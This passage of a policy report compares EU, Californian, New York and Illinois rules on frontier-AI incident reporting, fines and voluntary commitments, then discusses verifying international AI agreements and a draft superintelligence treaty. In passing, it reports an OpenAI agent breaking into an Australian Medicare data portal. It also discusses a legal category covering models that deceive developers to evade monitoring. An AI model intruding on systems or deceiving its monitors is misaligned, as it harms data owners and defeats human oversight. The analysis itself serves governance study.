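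The Commission can also demand documents and information, or access to the model to run its own tests. This makes it harder for a company to narrow a report by leaving things out. Suppose a company's incident report omits three failed safety tests, which the company says it considered irrelevant. If the Commission then asks for all the test results and the company leaves out those three again, the incomplete answer is a separate ground for a fine.

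Fines became possible only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. The European Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) that its AI Office will continue to start with technical discussions. If those fail, the office can make formal requests, impose fines, or require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

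### What changes when a company leaves the Code of Practice

Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the Code gets a simpler way to prove compliance. According to its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it offered them some leniency in the first year if they could not carry out every commitment immediately. Signing can also reduce a later fine, because the Commission must consider commitments under the Code when setting the amount. In return, signatories accept more exact duties. For serious incidents, the Code's 2025 text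 replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

A signatory to the Code can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Its duties continue because they come from the Act. It must still notify the Commission of its largest models, report serious incidents and answer questions. To show that it complies, it must now tell the AI Office which measures it uses instead of the Code's and explain why they are enough, for example by comparing the two sets of measures one by one. The Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

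Suppose a company withdraws from the Code in October because it finds the deadlines too tight. In November one of its models causes a serious incident, which the company reports after twenty days. The Code's deadlines no longer apply, but the Commission could still cite them as evidence of how quickly a careful company can report. Leaving the Code lets the company argue that twenty days was soon enough, but it also exposes the company to more questions about how it meets its other duties. A state that withdraws from a treaty gains much more, because its duty to report under that treaty ends.

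### California lets the company write its own rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it deals with catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover how the company tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors, protects the model from theft and responds to incidents. The company largely decides what the framework says, but it can face a penalty for breaking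 it.

However, the company may rewrite the framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, a framework might say that outside experts will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons. The company breaks the law if it skips those tests while that promise stands. But if it first changes the text to say that it will use outside experts "where appropriate", and publishes the change with its reasons, it can probably skip them lawfully. SB 53 therefore lets a company weaken its commitments as long as it does so openly. The law also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague from the start.

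Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers of a redacted framework at least know that something is missing, while a state's report under the Council of Europe convention may omit information without readers knowing.

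A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury
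- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under this definition, a foreign intelligence service could copy a company's best model without the company having to tell the state, as long as nobody was hurt. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed some categories during drafting to incidents that cause harm. That spares companies from reporting every attempted break-in, but the state may not learn of a theft until someone has died, when it is too late to prevent the death.

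The law is most flexible about models that a company uses internally. A company may use a new model for months to write code or do research before releasing it to the public. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". The company only has to tell the office in writing what schedule it has chosen. If it reported every January, the summary of a February assessment would arrive eleven months later, when the model might already be on sale or out of date. The attorney general could argue in court that a yearly schedule is unreasonable, but the law doesn't give the office power to reject the schedule in advance.

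SB 53 lets developers avoid some reporting in two other ways. First, the state may accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute if it is about as strict or stricter. Companies that opt for the federal rule need not send incident reports to California unless that rule requires them to. Second, the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. If a defence contract forbade a company to reveal how it used a model, the company could leave that use out of its summaries.

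### New York and Illinois tighten the schedule

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027 and borrow most of California's text, including its definition of an incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the amended RAISE Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the version of SB 315 that the state senate passed, before the governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

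| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that make this reasonable to believe | The developer has facts that make it reasonable to believe an incident has occurred |
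| Slower schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer chooses it and informs the state | The state office must agree | The state agency apparently must agree |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

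When the reporting period starts matters almost as much as how long it lasts. In California, a company might say that it had at first seen only odd log entries and did not "discover" an incident until its investigators finished three weeks later. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start when the company sees the log entries, if they already make it reasonable to believe that an incident has occurred.

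Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that these laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which means practically every major developer in the world. A company cannot escape them by moving its headquarters. From January, California's 15-day deadline will also matter less, since a company that has to report to New York within 72 hours gains little by waiting another twelve days to report to California.

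Large developers must also file a disclosure statement in New York and Illinois before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and people the state can contact. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's regulator may add reporting requirements by rule, so it can close some gaps without new legislation.

Illinois goes furthest with its audits. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of documents that the developer published with redactions, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Such an audit would catch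 the developer that skipped the outside tests it had promised in its framework.

The audit is less certain to catch a missing incident report. In the Senate's version, the auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor might still come across an unreported incident when checking whether the company followed its own procedures, but the text does not require the auditor to look for one. The state agency is entitled only to the redacted audit report, so the auditor may know more about the company than the agency does.

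The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. New York's original bill also required outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Congress could still override the duties in all three state laws, which would free every developer from them at once. Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review notes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law.

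### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal for data on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was late in telling the Australian government, but it had no clear deadline. Until officials know about an intrusion, they cannot check which records an agent read, close the gap it used or warn other agencies that run the same software.

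The American laws might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. If nobody was injured, it would not count as a loss of control under California's definition, which New York and Illinois copied. It would count if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Even when an incident must be reported, the report might not reach the country where it happened. California may pass reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York may share them with "other governmental entities", which might be broad enough to include a foreign government, but nothing obliges it to. A company could comply by reporting to New York on the second day while the government that runs the portal knew nothing about the incident. A 72-hour deadline therefore also needs a rule about who must be warned.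 For an intrusion, that should include the system's owner, who can act on the warning immediately.

### Promises that a company can take back

A company can drop a voluntary commitment without breaking any of these laws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable. The policy once included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

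Anthropic still reports under the rewritten policy, which is built on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. But while the old pledge should have led the company to pause if it admitted that its safeguards were inadequate, it may now publish the same admission and continue. This is defensible, because a developer that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Still, it shows why other companies or governments should not base their own restraint on one developer's policy.

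If a company puts a pause pledge of this kind in its California framework, SB 53 requires it to keep the pledge for as long as the text remains there. The company can later remove the pledge, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company that changes a purely voluntary policy has no duty to explain why.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that dismissed its auditor would break its promise to the president without breaking the law, but from 2028 it would face a penalty in Illinois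 if it did not hire an auditor for the yearly check.

### Would the fines deter anyone?

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, this gives:

maximum EU fine = 0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The company takes in about €55 million a day, so the fine equals roughly eleven days of revenue. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Even if a dollar were worth a full euro, the company would take in that amount in less than half an hour, and California would have to prove about 600 separate violations to match the EU's maximum.

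Suppose that the company finds a serious incident just before a product launch, and that reporting it would delay the launch and cost €40 million in profit. If it cares only about money, it will hide the incident when

€40 million > chance of a fine × size of the fine

If the company expects a fine of €600 million, reporting the incident is cheaper than hiding it once the chance of a fine exceeds about 7 per cent. If it expects a fine of $1 million, hiding the incident is cheaper even if the fine is certain. On these figures, the EU's maximum fine could deter concealment, but California's could not.

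The EU figure is a maximum, however. Fines must be proportionate, the company has a right to be heard first, and the EU's highest court can reduce the amount. If the company expects a fine of €60 million instead, the chance of being fined must exceed 67 per cent for honesty to be the less expensive choice. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the market may therefore worry the company more than any fine, because it could lose months of sales.

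California's penalty also has some value as a deterrent. The attorney general has to sue to collect it, and customers and investors would learn from the lawsuit that the company had hidden a dangerous incident. That could cost the company far more than $1 million. The penalty may also be enough to enforce duties that cost little to perform, such as publishing a framework. But developers that have trained a frontier model and earn less than $500 million a year must report incidents without facing this penalty, because the penalty clause in all three state laws covers only large developers.

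Lawmakers had considered heavier fines. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California cut its maximum from $10 million, and New York cut its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even $30 million is about half a day's revenue for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, so the original amounts would not have changed the calculation above much.

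### The case against heavier fines

Heavy fines can make a company less willing to look for incidents. The duty to report starts when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. If a late report could bring a €600 million fine, a manager may prefer not to order the investigation that would trigger the deadline, or may tell engineers to avoid the word "incident" in their messages. New York's and Illinois's wording makes this kind of avoidance harder but does not prevent it, because someone still has to collect the facts.

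Companies might also react by reporting everything. An office with a few specialists could receive hundreds of notices about harmless glitches and overlook the one that matters. A company that faces a very large fine will send lawyers to the technical discussions that the AI Office prefers, so engineers may explain less about what went wrong. This hurts regulators most when a field is new and they depend on companies to explain how the systems fail.

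Smaller companies have a further objection. The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined half of that for one negligent mistake, although the Commission would have to explain why the fine was proportionate.

These are good reasons not to punish every late report severely, but they don't justify a limit of $1 million per violation for a company that knowingly hides an incident. California law requires courts to set penalties by severity, but the limit leaves them little room to do so. A better law would keep fines low for companies that report late but honestly, and tie the maximum to turnover for companies that conceal an incident or lie about it. Companies would then have a reason to come forward even after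 missing the deadline.

A larger maximum fine still does little if nobody discovers the violation. When a company hides an incident, the regulator sees no overdue report, so it usually has to learn of the incident from someone else. In the EU, businesses that build products on a model can complain to the European Commission about its provider, including over unreported incidents. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general. The RAISE Act has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If the only people who know that a model deceived its monitors are engineers who fear for their jobs, the company is very unlikely to be fined.

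## What could other states still verify after reports stop?

Suppose Norland stops sending its quarterly lists and turns inspectors away. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verifiers could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. But Norland's neighbours still would not know whether it has bought 5,000 new chips or 500,000, or what it is doing with them. To find out, they need evidence that Norland does not control, such as the sales records of a chip maker in Estmark.

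Baker and colleagues published their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, before formal peer review. They divide the verification of rules on large-scale AI into two tasks: checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules, and looking for large undeclared uses. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever route inspectors watch less well. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but an undeclared data centre only 40 per cent of the time, the state can choose the data centre and face about a 40 per cent risk of being caught.

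Once Norland stops declaring its chips, its neighbours can only search for undeclared ones. They also have more to find, because every chip Norland has acquired since its last list is undeclared.

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of check, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover both tasks, so that one can make up for the failure of another:

- security features inside the chips that record what the chips do
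- devices that sample the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use, combined with tests of the operator's records
- programmes that encourage employees to report violations
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

According to the paper, intelligence gathering may work without the inspected state's help. Whistleblower programmes could continue in a weaker form. The other four methods need access to the state's chips or staff.

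### Checks that end when the host stops helping

The simplest check is to count the chips on site. Each state registers the data centres that hold its AI chips, and inspectors visit to compare a random sample of chips with the register. Cameras and controls at the gates then show whether any chips leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that states could start this at once, because it requires permission to enter rather than new technology. If Norland withdraws that permission, the cameras may go on recording, but inspectors cannot collect the footage and have only their last count to rely on.

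Counting also reveals very little about use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that without special tools, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations. Researchers have therefore proposed that operators keep records of their computing jobs and let a verifier test them, in four steps:

1. The operator records the code and data for each job and saves copies of the AI model at intervals during training.
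2. The verifier picks some stretches of the work at random and repeats them on a small computing cluster that both sides have secured.
3. If the results roughly match the operator's saved copies, that is evidence that the operator did the work it recorded. Further tests look for faked records.
4. The verifier adds up the computing time that the confirmed jobs required and subtracts it from the time that was available.

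For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If confirmed jobs explain 6.9 million of them, the operator has 300,000 chip-hours left to explain, as much as the whole site provides in 30 hours.

The verifier can repeat only a small share of the work and still have a good chance of finding a large deception. If 5 per cent of the recorded stretches are false, and a repeat always exposes a false one, then for 60 random repeats:

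chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The method depends entirely on the operator's code, data and saved models. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures governments will guard this material as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Even a cooperative state might hesitate to provide it, and after a suspension the verifier would no longer receive the material it needs to repeat the operator's computations.

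Devices in or beside the chips could make verifiers less dependent on the operator's own records. A security feature inside a chip could sign a record of the code and data it ran. A separate device could sample the traffic between chips, and a power meter could show whether the chips were working harder than the declared jobs required. Scher and Thiergart also describe wiring chips so that they have fast connections only within groups of, say, 128. The slow connections between groups would let a model answer users in text but would make a large training run very inefficient. Inspectors would need cameras and visits to confirm that nobody had changed the wiring, but they would not need to see any code.

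Some devices could report from a distance. A chip could answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. But Norland could end these reports by disconnecting the chips. The neighbours would notice the silence, but they could not tell from it whether Norland had moved the chips, switched them off or left them running. (Chips that stop working without a fresh licence would put pressure on Norland, but that is enforcement rather than evidence.)

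### Evidence the host does not control

Chip sales are the best starting point after a suspension, because Norland's neighbours can add them to the last verified count. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. If those factories record the identity and buyer of every chip, and exporting countries keep corresponding customs records, the neighbours can continue counting Norland's imports without its permission.

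Sales records do not show what Norland does with the chips, and they miss smuggled chips and any that Norland makes itself. Scher and Thiergart know of no central register of the millions of AI chips already in use, so the neighbours would need a reliable count of Norland's existing stock before the suspension began. Even so, Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips from the factory onwards more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

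Satellites can photograph new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But Scher and Thiergart write that AI data centres are unlikely to be distinguishable from other data centres in these images, and may even be mistaken for ordinary industrial buildings. They think a search for secret sites might work if it only had to find those with more than 50,000 chips. Baker and colleagues use satellite images and information from suppliers only to supplement their six layers of verification, because neither is reliable enough on its own.

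A site's power use gives a rough idea of how many chips it could hold. Suppose thermal images suggest that a Norland site uses 140 megawatts. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site could run 100,000 chips. But if the neighbours know only that each chip needs between 1.2 and 2 kilowatts, the site could run anywhere from 70,000 to about 117,000. Electricity bills would narrow the range, but Norland's power company holds them. A power estimate alone would also not show whether the site was training a new model or answering customers' questions.

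Intelligence agencies might find out what the chips are doing by recruiting people, intercepting messages or gaining access to computers. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Convincing other governments is harder. Estmark may refuse to reveal how it obtained a document, and Norland can call the document a forgery, as Iran did with material it said came from Israel. Smaller countries with weak agencies would have to decide whether to trust Estmark.

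An employee who comes forward can explain things that satellite images could not show. In the programme Baker and colleagues describe, a state regularly sends relevant staff to the verifier's office, so that someone with a violation to report does not stand out. Employees can also tell the verifier whether declarations about their own work are true. A suspension would end those visits, but the employees would still have their knowledge. By Baker and colleagues' count, the published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 name 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini name 1,254.

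Norland's neighbours could still offer whistleblowers asylum, a safe way to make contact and a reward for confirmed information, but they should not expect many people to accept. Once Norland had withdrawn permission to report to a foreign inspectorate, it might treat such a report as spying, and the employee would bear that risk. A small, loyal team may also include no whistleblower, and as AI systems take over more engineering work, fewer people may need to know about a project.

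Anyone can collect public information. Krawec proposes a database modelled on one at the IAEA, which gathers news, company announcements, scientific papers and other public material twice a day for analysts to review. A version for AI could add patents and shipping information about computing equipment. Researchers could build it without permission from any state or company. Its coverage would have gaps, which would grow if Norland told its companies to publish less.

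### How ready are these measures?

Krawec discusses three of the IAEA's tools in detail and rates the feasibility of each. He rates the public database high, and voluntary reports by developers medium because companies have to agree to them. A detailed inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest of the three to Norland's quarterly list, rates low because no international body has the power to demand one. The ratings are therefore higher for tools that need nobody's consent, which is an advantage after a suspension. But they measure how easy a tool is to set up, and the public database, the easiest, would probably reveal the least about a secretive state.

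Baker and colleagues judge that states could begin whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work with relatively little preparation, although it is unclear how reliable these would be. They expect that a determined state could get around checks based on chips and monitoring devices until engineers solve several hard problems. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by their calculation.

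Scher and Thiergart find that the great majority of the methods they survey need years of research and development. They still think states could probably verify many AI agreements soon, because inspectors with enough physical access often don't need advanced technology. The table below gives their estimates for individual measures, and the last column applies this section's test to each.

| Measure | Time until it could be ready | Does it still work after a suspension? |
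|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in data centres | Under 1 year | No |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates | Under 2 years | No |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | 1 to 5 years | No, because someone has to examine them |
| Remote checks of a chip's location | 2 to 4 years | Only if the host leaves the chips connected |
| Satellite searches for data centres | Under 1 year | Yes, with the limits described above |
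| Keeping track of key specialists | Under 1 year | Partly |

Scher and Thiergart's optimism about early agreements therefore does not extend to a state that has stopped cooperating. They write that verification needs "some participation from monitored countries", and a state that expels inspectors removes the access that was meant to make up for the missing technology.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is also optimistic, finding that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Shih and colleagues were more cautious in November 2026. They discuss three complementary approaches (oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification) and conclude that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing. They also want public authorities and companies to help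 work out which arrangements both China and the United States could accept.

On a natural reading of those three names, inspections count as oversight, repeated computing jobs as proof, and monitoring devices as infrastructure. All three depend on the host's cooperation. A government could invest in all three approaches and still know very little a month after the other side suspended its duties, unless it had also arranged for evidence from outside.

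### How fast does a verified count go out of date?

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose inspectors confirm in January that Norland has exactly 1,000,000 AI chips, and then lose access. From sales records and satellite images, the neighbours can rule out growth of more than 3 per cent a month, but they cannot see smaller additions. Assume also that Norland does not scrap or export any chips. After *n* months:

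largest possible stock = 1,000,000 × 1.03ⁿ

| Months since the last count | Smallest possible stock | Largest possible stock | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 1,125,509 | 125,509 chips |
| 12 | 1,000,000 | 1,425,761 | 425,761 chips |

After four months, the possible extra chips could support a major project. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and runs at 40 per cent of that, 125,509 of them would take about 23 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's law applies. After a year, the uncertainty in the chip count is more than three times as large. Because newer chips are usually faster, Norland's total computing power could have grown faster than its chip count.

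Better outside evidence would slow this growth in uncertainty. If the neighbours improved their customs records enough to rule out additions of more than 0.5 per cent a month, the uncertainty after a year would be about 61,700 chips instead of 425,761. They would still know nothing about how Norland was using the million chips they had counted, but they could be more confident that it had not built a second large fleet.

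The uncertainty also remains after cooperation resumes. Suppose Norland readmits inspectors after 12 months and declares 1,100,000 chips. The inspectors can count those, but they cannot rule out another 325,761 elsewhere. Norland may be telling the truth but be unable to prove it, so a suspension can hurt even a state that did nothing wrong during it. IAEA inspectors have the same difficulty with Iran's centrifuges.

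The 3 per cent limit is the weakest part of the illustration because it depends on the neighbours knowing the most that Norland could have bought or made each month. If Norland opened its own chip factory during the suspension, the neighbours would have to raise the limit, perhaps without knowing by how much.

### Why are model weights harder to account for?

Inspectors who return to a plant can still compare its uranium stock with the last inventory, because the stock does not grow in storage. Chips are harder to distinguish from other equipment at a distance, but each chip can be in only one place at a time, and very few factories can make them.

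Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors who find it still there learn nothing about how many copies exist. The nuclear formula for material unaccounted for fails for weights because the stock can double without a delivery, and nothing goes missing from the site that supplied the copy.

The files are also small. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes. A two-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues price at $90, could hold 14 copies. They therefore recommend that verifiers account for computing power rather than data or algorithms. AI chips occupy large sites and have fairly specialised uses, so inspectors can track them without searching every office and laptop.

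Scher and Thiergart suggest that strong security could keep a model's weights from leaving a data centre, while inspectors monitor the site closely. This would work only while the monitoring continued. If inspectors were shut out for three months, they could not later confirm that the weights had stayed inside.

Inspectors would also need to find out whether the company had trained the model further or removed a safeguard during the gap. To check the company's account, they would need the training data and the copies of the model saved during training, which might no longer exist. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could protect privacy by keeping sensitive data only briefly, perhaps for days. That is reasonable while inspections are frequent, but in a three-month suspension most of the records would be deleted before inspections resumed.

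Unlike uranium, a computer file can be given a reliable fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Almost any change to the file produces a different code. If Norland sent the inspectorate fingerprints of its computing records each week, inspectors could later confirm that nobody had altered those records since. The fingerprints would reveal nothing useful about the contents, so Norland might keep sending them even during a dispute over other reports. They would not prove that the original records were true or complete, and inspectors could check them only if Norland preserved the files and handed them over.

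### Should states build measures that survive a suspension?

States cannot easily gather outside evidence if they wait until they need it. If exporting countries begin to record chip sales in April, after Norland has sent its letter, they will have no reliable total for the chips Norland bought in earlier years. An agreement should therefore require sales records and a full count of existing chips before anyone has a reason to hide chips.

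Outside evidence would also make suspension less useful as a threat. Norland can demand a concession in return for its next list if its neighbours depend entirely on its lists, but it has less to bargain with if they can already estimate its stock to within 5 per cent. This is true even if Norland would not mind losing its neighbours' reports.

According to IFP, an American policy institute, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP itself recommends that Washington use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that companies' own reports do not replace outside checks.

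The objection is that a state may refuse to join an agreement whose checks it cannot switch off. A device that kept sending data from Norland's data centres against its government's wishes would look like a spying tool, and Norland could fear that a rival would also use it for sabotage. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that discussions between the two countries are vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and security. Weaker checks could be worth accepting if they bring both powers into an agreement that neither would otherwise sign.

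Cryptography may help other states check Norland's AI models, but not after a suspension, because Norland has to run the tests. An article in Lawfare describes methods that let one side run an agreed test on its private data and prove the result to the other without revealing the data. Norland could show that a model had passed a safety test, for example, while keeping the weights secret. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary by Dong published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case for proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. These methods could make states more willing to cooperate.

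Sharing the benefits of AI could persuade hesitant states to accept more checks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the IAEA supports its members' peaceful nuclear work, and suggests that an AI agreement could similarly share safe applications of the technology. A country with little AI industry might accept inspectors in exchange for access to a good medical model. The United States and China already have capable models, so this offer would have the least effect on the countries whose participation matters most.

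The objection applies strongly to devices inside a data centre but much less to records kept elsewhere. Norland gives up little privacy when a factory in Estmark records a sale that the factory's staff already know about. States could therefore put the lasting measures outside the host's territory and let the host switch off the devices inside it, as long as the host cannot do so secretly. Norland would keep control of its own data centres, and its neighbours would know on the first day that the monitoring had stopped.

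This compromise suits a country that imports its chips. A country that designs and makes its own would leave few sales records abroad, so after a suspension its rivals would have to rely mainly on satellites, intelligence and people willing to talk. Negotiators therefore have a better reason to insist on monitoring such a country's chip factories, even though it could end that monitoring too. If it did, its rivals would at least know how many chips it had made up to that day.

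## What would proposed AI treaties do to a state that stops reporting or leaves?

Sales records and satellite images might show Norland's neighbours that it is buying chips it no longer declares. No AI treaty in force sets out how they should respond, though researchers have proposed several that might. The most detailed proposals set terms for a state that leaves, but provide much less guidance for when a state stays and stops reporting.

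### The strictest draft

The longest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as an example of an agreement to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from such AI is unacceptable, which explains the draft's severe terms.

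The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which other states could join later. Below the Council, a technical body would receive reports and coordinate inspections. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and puts runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Each party would owe three main kinds of report:

- A register of every cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register is due within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, with updates at least every 90 days.
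- Notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at least 14 days ahead. The technical body must approve the transfer.
- A report before any supervised training run, with all the code and data and an estimate of the computing operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing.

The register covers far smaller sites than Norland's list does. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 16 chips draw about 22 kilowatts, while Norland declares only data centres above 50 megawatts.

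A state may not start a training run that it has not reported, so if it stops reporting, it immediately loses permission to start new runs. A government that leaves chips off the register faces no such immediate consequence, because the chips keep working.

### What happens when the register does not arrive

Suppose Norland joins this agreement and later announces that it will stop sending registers. Any party may raise a concern. Norland must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

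If the explanation does not settle the matter, the party may ask the Executive Council for help, including a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Norland must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call. However, both Norland and the requesting party must approve the inspectors, so Norland could delay the inspection unless it had already accepted a list of names.

If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make Norland give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A party may take these actions without the Council's permission if it has credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. Except in an emergency, the party must first try measures such as sanctions,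 visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its reasons and say what would make it stop.

A missing register would not meet this test by itself. The draft presumes that anyone who trains AI without authorisation and above the draft's limits is aiming at superintelligence, but it does not presume this of a state that only conceals how many chips it has. Norland's neighbours would still need evidence of what the chips were doing, and they lose that evidence when a state shuts inspectors out.

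Under another article, chips "must be powered off" if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about how they are being used, even without proof of wrongdoing. The IAEA's Board can similarly act when inspectors cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material. But Norland would have to switch the chips off itself and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off, and a government that has just refused to report is unlikely to do either.

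The Council also needs consensus for its decisions. The United States and China can each block a finding against themselves, but Norland cannot because it has no seat. If China stopped sending registers, it could block the Council from finding a violation or ordering an inspection. The United States could still take a Protective Action on its own judgement, and then block any finding that it had gone too far. The draft therefore leaves the two countries whose reports matter most to rely on threats against each other, as the United States and Russia did under New START. Unlike New START, the draft lists military force among the options.

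### Leaving costs more than staying and refusing

A party to the MIRI agreement may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that several arms control treaties also use. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must transfer its chip clusters and chip-making equipment to Council-approved control outside its territory, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other states may still take Protective Actions against it if they have evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence.

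Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for comparison, requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal. *Article XV*, a version of the clause on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same notice period and surrender of hardware as the November 2025 text, but puts an international agency in charge. In the November 2025 text, members of the Executive Council share the oversight, so a departing state would hand over its chips under American and Chinese supervision.

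One of the drafters has said publicly that the team has no particular expertise in withdrawal clauses, expects states to negotiate hard over them and has little confidence in the draft's version.

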